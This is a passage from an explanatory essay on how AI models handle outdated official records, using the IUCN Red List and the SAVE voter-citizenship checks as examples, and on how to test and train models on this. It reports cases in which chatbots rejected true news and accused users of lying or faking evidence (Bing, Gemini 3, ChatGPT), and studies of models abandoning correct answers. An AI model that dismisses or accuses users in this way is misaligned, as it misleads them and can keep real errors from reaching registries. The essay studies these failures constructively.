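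A user might write that the oryx is no longer threatened. This is right, because the oryx is now listed as Near Threatened, which is outside the three threatened categories. A model still relying on the "Vulnerable" listing would wrongly correct the user.

Some scepticism about users is still reasonable. About 1 per cent of assessed species change category in a year, so a model whose information is a year old can start with a 1 per cent chance that a given species has changed category. Suppose that half of users would give the new category if it had changed, and that 5 per cent would give the same category by mistake if it hadn't. The user's statement is then ten times as probable if the category has changed, which raises the chance to 9 per cent. If the user adds that IUCN announced the change this week, a mistake is much less likely. If the rate of mistakes is 0.5 per cent instead of 5,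 the chance rises to 50 per cent.

These inputs are guesses, but even at 9 per cent, a model that always contradicted the user would be wrong roughly one time in 11. Looking up the entry takes a few seconds.

### Models that rejected true news

In February 2023 a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had been in cinemas for two months. The chatbot insisted that the film wasn't out yet because the year was 2022. When the user gave the correct year, it told them they were wrong and suggested that they apologise.

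TechCrunch reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar argument with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. The model's training data ran only to 2024, and it denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles, it accused him of faking them with AI. He then realised that he hadn't switched on its search tool. Once he did, the model checked the date and apologised.

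On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT denied the capture, while Claude and Gemini found the news and confirmed it.

People share strange failures more readily than ordinary successes, so these cases don't show how common false corrections are. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, models more often made the opposite mistake of accepting false statements, but they still rejected true corrections in 10 to 22 per cent of cases. That share could grow as developers train models to resist misinformation.

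### Before contradicting a user

A model can avoid most false corrections by following four steps in order:

1. Look up the current entry, and read the assessment date on it.
2. Compare that date with the model's training cutoff and with any date the user gave.
3. If the user and the entry still disagree, ask where the user's information comes from.
4. Only then decide whether to contradict the user.

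For the teacher's quiz, the model needs only the first step. It finds that the whale is listed as Vulnerable and writes the quiz without mentioning that it remembered a different status.

If the teacher had copied "Endangered" from an old zoo sign, the model should correct it in a way that explains the difference:

> IUCN moved the sei whale from Endangered to Vulnerable on 3 December 2026, so I've used Vulnerable. Older signs and books will still have Endangered.

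A model that can't look anything up has to skip the first step, and should tell the user so:

> I have the sei whale as Endangered, but my information stops in mid-2026. Did you see Vulnerable in a recent update? If so, I'll use that.

The third step matters most when the user knows something that isn't in the registry. In 2016 a botanist from Rio de Janeiro could have told a model that the guarajuba, still officially Extinct in the Wild, was growing nearby. Looking up the category would only have made the model more confident in the error, but the dates would have shown that the botanist's information was 17 years newer. The model should have asked who had identified the trees and whether anyone had planted them. If the answers were good, the model would have had no grounds to correct the botanist, who might still have wanted to know how the Red List classified the species.

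Asking for a source can be tiresome too. If someone mentions a whale's category in a birthday poem, nothing depends on it, and the model can let it go.

### How an error becomes entrenched

A false correction does more damage if the user was about to report the error. Suppose the Red List has a frog as Least Concern, but a disease has since emptied most of its streams. The error could then become entrenched as follows:

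1. A park ranger notices that the frogs have gone and asks a model whether the species is in trouble. The model replies that it is Least Concern. The ranger assumes that the specialists know better and reports nothing.
2. A consultant's study, a school worksheet and an encyclopedia page all repeat "Least Concern". Their writers may have used the same model, and most of them leave out the date.
3. Later readers find the category in several places and take this as independent support. Models do so too, as the experiments with repeated tables suggest.
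4. The next ranger faces more apparent agreement and is easier to talk out of reporting. IUCN has received no new information about this frog, so the entry stays near the end of the queue for reassessment.

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in a 1992 paper how sensible people can settle on a wrong answer in this way. In their model, people decide one after another whether a claim is true. Each person has a private clue, which is right with probability p, and can see the earlier people's decisions but not their clues.

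The first person follows her own clue. If the second person's clue conflicts with her decision, he tosses a coin. Once the first two have made the same decision, the third should copy them whatever her own clue suggests, because their two decisions together outweigh it. Her decision therefore reveals nothing about her clue. The fourth person is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after that. The economists called this an informational cascade. The chance that the group ends up in a wrong one is

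(1 − p)(2 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²)

If each clue is right 70 per cent of the time, a crowd of hundreds is wrong about 25 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than the 30 per cent for a single person relying on their own clue. If 100 people had shared their clues and gone with the majority, they would almost never have been wrong.

A Red List entry starts from much better evidence than one person's clue, so people who copy it will usually be right. The danger is that the ranger's clue, like the third person's, never becomes public.

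Cascades in the 1992 model are also fragile, because everyone in the model knows the later decisions carry no information, so a little new public evidence can overturn the consensus. An entrenched entry may be harder to correct, because readers usually can't tell that five web pages copied the same assessment.

Wikipedia has well-documented cases in which copies of an error were later cited as evidence for it. In 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to add that people also call it the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Eric Randall recounted in the *New Yorker* in 2014 that several British newspapers and a book from the University of Chicago Press later used the name. The Wikipedia article then cited one of the newspapers as its source for the name.

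It can be hard to correct a Wikipedia article from first-hand knowledge, as the novelist Philip Roth found in 2012. The article on his novel *The Human Stain* mentioned a claim that the life of the critic Anatole Broyard had inspired it. Roth asked for the claim's removal, and an administrator replied that Wikipedia needed secondary sources. The administrator had a point, since reviewers had made the comparison and authors aren't always reliable about their own work. Roth then published an open letter in the *New Yorker*, which served as the secondary source, but few people who notice an error can publish a correction there.

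### How long an error could last

A simple calculation shows how much a model could delay a correction. Suppose that n people a year notice an error and would normally report it, that the registry reviews the entry after k reports, and that models dissuade a share d of those people. The review then comes after

k / (n × (1 − d)) years

Suppose 20 people a year would report an error in the record, and 10 reports trigger a review. If models dissuade none of them, the review starts after six months. If models dissuade 90 per cent, only two reports arrive each year and the review starts after five years.

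| Share of people dissuaded | Reports per year | Time until review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 6 months |
| 50% | 10 | 1 year |
| 75% | 5 | 2 years |
| 90% | 2 | 5 years |
| 99% | 0.2 | 50 years |

As d rises, the delay grows slowly at first and then very fast. The share d also depends on how many people consult a model. If half do, and 90 per cent of those decide not to report because of its answer, d is 45 per cent and the review comes after 11 months. The five-year delay requires nearly everyone to ask a model first, which isn't the case today but may be in future.

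Real registries don't wait for a fixed number of reports, and one well-documented message from a botanist might be enough. If so, the first report would come after about 18 days without models and six months with them, still ten times as long.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who notices an error would report it. Most people probably don't bother, and a model could help here. If only two of the 20 report the error on their own, the review takes five years. A model that persuaded half of the other 18 to report it would cut this to about 11 months.

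### Citizenship checks in the United States

In the United States, people can lose their place on the voter roll because an official record is outdated. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system, which searches government databases for a person's citizenship or immigration status. For most of SAVE's 40 years, agencies used it to check whether immigrants could receive public benefits. In 2025 the government connected it to Social Security records and let states check whole voter rolls at once.

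Social Security records are often slow to show that an immigrant has become a citizen. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the agency has historically relied on them to report the change voluntarily, according to PolitiFact. ProPublica reported that several audits had found the agency's citizenship data outdated or incomplete, especially for naturalised citizens.

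SAVE checks those records first, according to emails that The Texas Tribune and ProPublica obtained for a joint investigation in February 2026. If the records don't show that a voter is a citizen, SAVE searches other databases, but it can't always match the voter to an entry there. Some of the most accurate records belong to the Department of Homeland Security, USCIS's parent agency, but SAVE could not search them without an immigration number, which officials couldn't always find.

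Later checks cleared many of the people whom SAVE had flagged:

| Place | Flagged or unverified after SAVE | Result of later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 | At least 578 were citizens |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 were citizens, 14 had stated on their forms that they weren't, 58 unresolved |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | More than half were citizens |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 left on the revised list |
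| Utah | 8,836 | 486 left after staff review; one confirmed noncitizen |

The Utah figures come from FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026), and the Texas total comes from Hutzler's *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges* (2026). Hutzler writes for Democracy Docket, an outlet that campaigns against such purges, but the figure is from the Texas government. It means that 21 per cent of the state's flags were wrong.

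In February the joint investigation had confirmed only a little over 5 per cent of flagged voters as citizens in the 97 Texas counties that supplied data. The share later rose to 21 per cent because officials checked more people, not because SAVE got worse. Even that is a minimum, since a citizen who never answers the letter stays unconfirmed. SAVE also found people who weren't eligible. *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026) reports that Texas referred 117 people for investigation.

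The government's figures sound much better. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the government told the Court the new SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens. That is about one voter in 2,300. According to The Washington Times (2026), USCIS told Congress that its staff got the right answer in 98 per cent of manual checks in 2025, down from 99 per cent the year before.

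A system with high overall accuracy can still be wrong about many of the people it flags, because very few noncitizens are on the voter rolls. The 578 confirmed errors in Texas are about 0.003 per cent of the state's 18 million voters but more than a fifth of the people flagged there. A model that had read only the 98 per cent figure might tell a flagged voter that the government is almost certainly right, which the figure doesn't support.

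Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, acknowledged to The Texas Tribune and ProPublica that the system can't always find the latest information on people born abroad. He said states must decide what to do with the results. The Texas secretary of state's office said it hadn't reviewed the flags before sending them to counties because it isn't an investigative agency. Some counties checked the names against other records, while others just sent letters demanding proof of citizenship. Missouri told local officials to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the results.

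The burden of proof therefore often fell on the voter. Anthony Nel, who comes from South Africa, became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalised. Texas flagged him, and his county removed him from the rolls when he didn't answer its letter in time (Joffe-Block, 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*). He had to renew his passport and show it to election officials before they reinstated him. USCIS acknowledges that SAVE can't verify some categories of citizens born abroad.

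Local officials caught many of the errors because they trusted what they knew. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, looked up the second person on her list and found on his registration form the initials of a colleague who had registered him at his naturalisation ceremony. About 70 Missouri clerks from both parties complained in a letter to the speaker of the state's House. In April 2026, the Texas secretary of state wrote to federal officials about the accuracy of the data, as Contreras (2026) reported in *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool*.

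USCIS sent corrected results to at least five states and added passport records, which are more up to date for some naturalised citizens. If Lennon had asked and believed a model that simply deferred to the federal result, she might have suspended a man her own office had registered as a new citizen.

A federal judge blocked the new SAVE in June 2026, mainly because it broke privacy and other federal laws. On 25 September the Supreme Court allowed the government to use it again for now.

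These errors didn't involve chatbots, but users will ask models about them. Someone who writes "I became a citizen in 2019, but the county says I'm not" has much better evidence than the Social Security record. The model should explain that the record may be out of date and warn them to send their proof before the deadline, because the county can act on the record even if it is wrong. It can also suggest that they ask Social Security to update its entry, so the mistake doesn't recur in the next search.

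### What deference prevents

Deferring to official records also stops many false claims, probably more than it stops true ones. Suppose 100 people tell a model that an entry is wrong, and ten of them are right. A model that always defers to the registry corrects 90 people who are mistaken and ten who are right. If it always accepted the user's claim, it would be wrong 90 times instead of ten.

Models can also be good at correcting people. In a study in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Users would lose this benefit if models stopped arguing with them.

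A model can look up the entry and ask the user for a source, instead of always siding with the registry or always siding with the user. It would still correct most of the 90 users who are wrong, because few of them will have anything newer than the registry. Losing a correct report from one of the other ten can do more harm than failing to correct a mistaken user, because the false belief stays mostly with that user, while the lost report can leave the entry wrong for everyone who consults it. The difference is smaller if the 90 would have posted their mistakes online, where other people and models could pick them up.

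How much harm models do through entrenchment is uncertain, because researchers have measured only some parts of the mechanism:

| Part of the mechanism | Evidence for AI models |
|---|---|
| Models reject true recent facts | Reported cases, and a minority of answers in experiments |
| Models change people's beliefs | Measured, here for conspiracy theories |
| Models treat copies as extra support | Measured with invented facts |
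| Models learn repeated facts more readily | Measured |
| People don't report a registry error because of a model | Inferred |
| Registries correct errors later as a result | Inferred |

The evidence on learning comes from Kandpal and colleagues (2023), who found that models answered a question correctly more often when their training data contained more documents relevant to it. The five-year delay depends on the two inferred parts. The ranger's silence is plausible, given how much people in other experiments relied on a model's wrong answers, but a ranger who has seen an empty stream may be harder to persuade than someone answering survey questions. A registry could find out by asking people who report errors whether they consulted a model first and what it told them. This would miss everyone who gave up on reporting an error, so researchers would also need to survey rangers, botanists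 and others likely to notice errors.

### Sending doubts to the registry

A model can reduce the risk of entrenchment without deciding who is right, by helping the user to report the doubt. The ranger could get this answer:

> The Red List has this frog as Least Concern, but that assessment is from 2014 and may not cover what you've seen. IUCN's amphibian specialists could use your records. Would you like help writing to them?

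The model can then ask for what an assessor would need, such as the places and dates of each visit, how long the ranger searched, any photographs, and whether the season was unusually dry. It can also check whether the published assessment already mentions the disease. If it does, the ranger doesn't need to write. The model should keep the ranger's observations separate from its own guesses. The ranger should send the message, because the specialists may have questions that only someone who was there can answer.

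A correction to the Red List usually best begins with an ordinary message to the specialist group, because a formal petition requires an argument based on the List's criteria.

Models could make reports so easy to write that registries can't read them all. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that about 20 per cent of that year's submissions were worthless AI-written text and that only about 5 per cent had identified a real flaw. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 because bad reports were taking up a small team's time.

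Red List specialists offer no rewards for reports, which removes one motive for sending poor ones, but they have little time to spare. If models prompted one report a year about each of the list's old entries, of which there are at least 52,000, and each report took half an hour to read and answer, the work would take at least 26,000 hours a year, or roughly 14 full-time staff. Most of the reports would contain only the fact that the entry is old, which IUCN already knows.

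A model should therefore suggest a report only when the user has something that the registry may lack, such as a first-hand observation, an unpublished count or a new paper. An old date or the model's own suspicion isn't enough. If 200 users write in because the same model told them that a category looked wrong, all 200 messages repeat that model's doubt.

With users' consent, a developer could do some of the sorting by combining reports about the same species, removing duplicates and sending each specialist group a short list every few months, with first-hand evidence at the top. The developer should agree on the format with the registry first and track how many reports lead to a change. If hardly any do, its models are too quick to suggest filing a report.

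## Testing and training a model to handle outdated records

Developers can use a registry's update history to test how well a model decides when to defer to an entry, flag it as possibly outdated, or depart from it. They show the model what was available before an update and check its decision against the updated entry.

### Choosing the entries

The test needs entries that changed on a known date, such as those of the sei whale and the Arabian oryx on 3 December 2026. It also needs entries that assessors re-examined and kept, such as the snow leopard's in the same update. Another example, from Discover Wildlife, is the Queen Alexandra's birdwing butterfly, which stayed Endangered after a reassessment. An entry that nobody has reassessed can't serve as an unchanged case, because it may be outdated.

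Each changed entry should be paired with an unchanged one that has the same old category, a similar age and the same broad group of species. Otherwise a model could do well by flagging every Near Threatened species and ignoring the evidence.

Developers should also record why each category changed. According to BirdLife (2025), 145 bird species changed category in the 2024 update. Of these, 101 moved to a lower category of threat, but only seven did so because their situation had improved. A model that looked only for signs of recovery would miss the other 94. Finland's national Red List makes this information easy to collect, because its compilers record each species' previous category and the reason for any change (Laji.fi, *Reasons for change*).

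### Four conditions

The developer then presents the entries in four conditions:

| What the model sees | Right response if the entry later changed | Right response if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The old entry alone | Give the category and its date, with a flag if the age justifies one | The same |
| The old entry and good newer evidence | Depart, or flag if the evidence isn't strong enough | Defer |
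| The old entry and a weak contrary claim | Answer as if the claim weren't there | The same |
| A new entry that contradicts the model's memory | Accept the new category without a warning | Correct a user who wrongly reports a change |

A model that sees only an old entry can't tell whether the entry later changed. The developer can still check that the model flags old entries as possibly outdated more often than recent ones, and that it never departs from the record.

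The newer evidence should predate the update and ideally come from the surveys that the assessors later used. Unchanged entries also need new surveys that support the existing category. Otherwise, a model could learn that any new document means the category is wrong.

A weak claim might come from an undated web page, a press release from a group with a stake in the outcome, or a count that covered only half of a seabird's colonies. The claim should point to a category that the reassessment didn't support.

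Tests and training should present the new entry in several forms, such as IUCN's own page, a user's remark and a light-hearted news story. Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026), from a site that publishes only good news, gives the correct new categories for both the whale and the oryx. A model that can look up the entry should reach the same answer whichever form it is given.

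### Keeping the answers out of training data

The simplest protection is to use only changes made after the model's training cutoff. The December 2026 update works for today's models, but the next generation will probably have learned it, so developers need to rebuild the test from each new update.

Testing a model on information published after its training cutoff doesn't guarantee that the answers were absent from its training data. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers* (2026), a study of when models choose to search, drew its questions from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, months after the tested models' cutoffs, but couldn't rule out that earlier data had foreshadowed some of the events. The Red List has the same problem, since a charity's page gave the gopher tortoise's new category before IUCN published it.

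Developers should ask each question several times without any documents. If the model already gives the new category, they should set that entry aside. The same check shows whether the model remembers the old category, as it must for the test of a new entry.

They could also invent species and records, as Oh and colleagues did with 128 fictional organisations and other entities in their study of collection dates. A model can't have memorised invented records, but it also can't use real knowledge of the species, so they should only supplement real records.

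The developer also has to limit the model's searches to a fixed set of documents from before the update, because a live search would find the updated entry.

The answer key can also go out of date. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, checked the reference answers in three existing question sets. Of the errors they found, 86 per cent arose because the facts or the supporting pages had changed since someone wrote the answer.

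### What to measure

Four of the measures are simple error rates:

- Wrongful deference is the share of outdated entries that the model gives without qualification.
- Wrongful departure is the share of sound entries for which the model gives a different category as the more probable one.
- The false correction rate is the share of users with the right category whom the model tells they are wrong.
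- The needless flag rate is the share of sound entries that the model flags.

Flagging a 30-year-old entry as possibly outdated is reasonable even if a reassessment later confirms the category. The score should still include needless flags, because they take up the reader's time.

Calibration is about whether the model's probabilities are right. The developer asks how likely each entry is to be outdated and calculates the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

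Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the model's probability that the entry changed, and o is 1 if it changed and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the entry changed and 0.81 if it didn't.

A test in which half the entries are outdated can penalise a well-calibrated model. Suppose only 10 per cent of the entries users ask about are outdated, and a model with no other evidence assigns every entry a 10 per cent chance of being outdated. Its Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.41 on the balanced test, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always assigning 50 per cent. On a test with the same share of outdated entries as real use, it would score 0.09, while always assigning 50 per cent would still score 0.25.

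### A scoring example

Suppose a test has 100 changed and 100 unchanged entries. A model that gives an outdated entry without flagging it has missed an error and receives a penalty of 10. No model in this example departs from the record, so the only other penalty is for flags.

| Model | Missed errors | Flags | Total if a flag costs 1 | Total if a flag costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
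| Always flags | 0 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Flags 80 changed and 20 unchanged entries | 20 | 100 | 300 | 500 |

The model that always flags does best when the penalty for each flag is 1. It raises 100 more flags than the selective model, which adds 100 to its total penalty, but it avoids 20 missed errors that would add 200. When the penalty is 3, the extra flags add 300, which is more than the 200 it avoids. The two models tie when the penalty is 2.

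Plain accuracy would not show this, because the selective model treats 80 per cent of entries correctly and the other two 50 per cent each, whatever the penalty for a flag. Developers therefore have to set the penalties before they compare models, as they do with the rule for single answers.

Outdated entries are usually much rarer in use than in a balanced test, so the developer applies each model's error rates from the test to a realistic mixture. If 10 per cent of 1,000 questions concern outdated entries, the selective model flags 80 of those 100 entries and 180 of the 900 sound ones. With a penalty of 10 for each missed error and 1 for each flag, its 20 missed errors and 260 flags give a total penalty of 460.

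| Outdated share in use | Cost of a flag | Always defers | Always flags | Selective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 460 |
| 10% | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 980 |
| 5% | 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 330 |
| 5% | 3 | 500 | 3,000 | 790 |

In the last row, the model that always defers does best of the three, although it did worst on the balanced test under both scoring rules. The right share of outdated entries in a test depends on the product. At the yearly rates estimated earlier, 5 to 10 per cent would suit entries about five years old. The share of reassessed entries that changed would probably be too high an estimate, because IUCN gives priority to reassessing species whose category it suspects is wrong.

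### Existing benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test models on information that goes out of date, and each covers part of this design.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared monthly copies of Wikipedia and used the differences to write 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. In the prompt, they included the current date and the date each document was last modified, and told the model to prefer the newest information.

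Even so, adding one outdated passage lowered scores sharply. With one correct passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B scored 89 per cent and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 73. Adding an outdated passage reduced those scores to 66 and 34. The order of the passages mattered too. Given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 70B scored 84 per cent with the newest first and 61 with the oldest first. Qwen 7B did far better with the oldest first, scoring 62 per cent compared with 8.

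The HoH benchmark tests models on outdated entries both alongside good newer evidence and alone, because the search sometimes found only outdated pages. When models had only outdated pages, they often gave confident wrong answers. Every question is about a fact that changed, so the benchmark can't measure how often models flag records that are still correct.

Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the misleading documents in HoH and a similar benchmark are older than the correct one, so a model can succeed by choosing the newest document. They built a harder test of 144 questions by adding newer pages that answer a slightly different question, old pages with falsely recent dates, and fabricated pages.

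| Documents given with the correct one | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 70% |
| Outdated pages only | 65% | 64% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a different question | 56% | 62% |
| The same kinds, plus redated and fabricated pages | 43% | 43% |
| The same documents, with web addresses hidden | 34% | 35% |

This covers both the weak contrary claim and good newer evidence. The last row may overstate the models' weakness. Each fabricated page is a copy of the correct one with a name changed, so a model that can't see the page's address has little reason to distrust it. Two people checked 30 questions and could identify the right answer to each, but the researchers acknowledge that some others may be ambiguous.

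In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) came closer to the problem of an outdated official record. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance on medicine, law, software or platform policy had been reversed. They gave models the old guidance and counted how often the models abandoned answers they had got right without it. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Four open models followed matching up-to-date guidance in 97 to 100 per cent of trials, so their errors came from failing to tell which guidance still applied.

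In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues wrote 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents, where each amendment states what it replaces and when. In 116 of the questions, the prompt included a confident statement based on the wrong version. The best of nine models answered only 28 per cent of these correctly, even when given the right documents.

Another of their tasks shows why a test needs unchanged cases. Models had to decide whether a statement about the rules was accurate. Without documents, GPT-5.2 caught 92 per cent of the altered statements, but its accuracy on all the statements was only 59 per cent, which implies that it also rejected about three-quarters of the accurate ones. With retrieved documents, it caught 96 per cent of the altered statements and rejected about 30 per cent of the accurate ones.

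The table adds three studies described earlier.

| Study | Old entry alone | Good newer evidence | Weak contrary claim | New entry against memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Hu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Sobhani and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cattan and colleagues | No | Yes | Five questions | No |
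| Wu and colleagues | Yes, invented | Yes, with retrieval | No | No |
| Wallat and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |

"Partly" means that the researchers supplied new information but didn't select cases in which the model remembered the old answer. Only Cattan and colleagues scored unnecessary hedging directly. Like the earlier experiments, the four benchmarks described here don't include cases where an outdated official entry conflicts with better but less official evidence. A test built from update histories would cover such cases.

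### Showing the assessment date

Developers can easily give a model the date of each entry, but a date alone helps less than one might expect. The prompts in HoH already included dates. In the study by Wallat and colleagues, giving models today's date and a reminder to consider change helped some but not others.

Ahmed and colleagues tested dates more directly by showing four models the same old guidance at two dates, one while it was in force and one after its replacement. The dates alone changed the answers only a little. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

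A developer can label old copies of an entry with the date they were replaced, for example "replaced on 3 December 2026". This doesn't work for an entry that the registry hasn't replaced yet, because nobody knows whether or when it became wrong. A model that treated IUCN's "needs updating" label as an expiry date would reject many entries that are still correct.

It is better not to show a model the date on which a page was collected. Oh and colleagues found that showing the same true collection date for both versions of a page lowered five models' accuracy by 4 to 15 points compared with showing no date, though the drop was clear in only three. They suggest that developers check a model by swapping only the collection dates and seeing whether its answers change.

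### Requiring a fresh lookup

Searching raised the scores of all 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested, by between 2 and 31 points. GPT-5.4's score rose from 49 to 70 per cent. But most of the two best models' remaining failures came after the search, often because conflicting pages misled a model that had already found the right page.

General search also returns old pages. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine favour recent documents, the chance of an outdated document appearing in the top five results fell from 88 to 50 per cent, but the chance of a current one appearing also fell, from 87 to 70 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues reordered search results by relevance and date, which cut the rate of overturned answers by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The gain nearly disappeared without dates, and wrong dates could cause the method to favour outdated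 documents.

The model should fetch a registry entry directly from the official source. This solves most cases in which the model's memory is older than the registry. When the registry is outdated, the model also has to search for newer evidence.

### Giving instructions about sources

Telling a model to trust a certain source can make matters worse. Ahmed and colleagues told models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. With that instruction, old guidance overturned 75 per cent of a Qwen model's correct medical answers, up from 37 per cent, and 66 per cent of a Llama model's, up from 30 per cent. A developer who writes "always follow the Red List" should expect the model to defer wrongly more often. "Always prefer the newest source" has the opposite weakness, since a source with a false date can override a correct record.

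It seems better to ask the model to judge each document before it answers. In Hu and colleagues' test with redated and fabricated pages, a separate step that removed unreliable or irrelevant documents raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 43 to 58 per cent and Qwen3.8 27B's from 43 to 59. The same step lowered the score of GLM-4.7 Flash, a weaker model, from 35 to 20 per cent. When the only pages to remove were outdated ones, the step made little difference to the two stronger models.

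Asking a model to look for conflicts can also make it hedge needlessly. When Cattan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash identify the type of conflict first, its score on questions with real disagreements rose from 36 to 73 per cent, but its score on questions without any conflict fell from 78 to 75 per cent. The gain is well worth the loss if disagreements are common. Most questions to a registry involve none, so a developer should compare the gain and the loss on a realistic mix of questions.

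### Training with both penalties

Training could teach a model when to mention a doubt, if developers penalise both silence about outdated entries and needless hedging about sound ones. With only one of these penalties, the model would learn to flag either every entry or none.

The penalties in the scoring example could serve as the rewards, with −10 for missing an error, −1 for raising a flag and perhaps −20 for wrongly departing from the record. The developer could also reward the model's stated probability by its Brier score. A model gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability it actually assigns, so exaggerating or hiding its doubts doesn't help.

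Researchers don't seem to have tried this combination on registry entries. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on medical advice. Fine-tuning alone lowered Llama-3-8B's score for internal contradictions only from 0.45 to 0.43, but fine-tuning with retrieval lowered it to 0.26. Ministral-8B's score fell from 0.34 to 0.10 with both. However, the training always favoured the newer advice and included no penalty for hedging.

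Training a model to avoid one kind of mistake can cause another. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models were harder to mislead but also harder to correct. The fine-tuning against repetition bias mostly preserved the models' original preference for official sources. The training set should therefore include all four conditions, with changed and unchanged entries in each. If half the training entries are outdated, the developer should also weight the entries so that the proportion of outdated ones matches real use. Otherwise, the model may learn to doubt half the entries it sees.

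The developer should then test the model on an update later than any in its training data, and on a different set of records, such as drug labels. A model that does well only on the Red List may have learned which kinds of species tend to change category, which won't help it judge whether a drug label is out of date.
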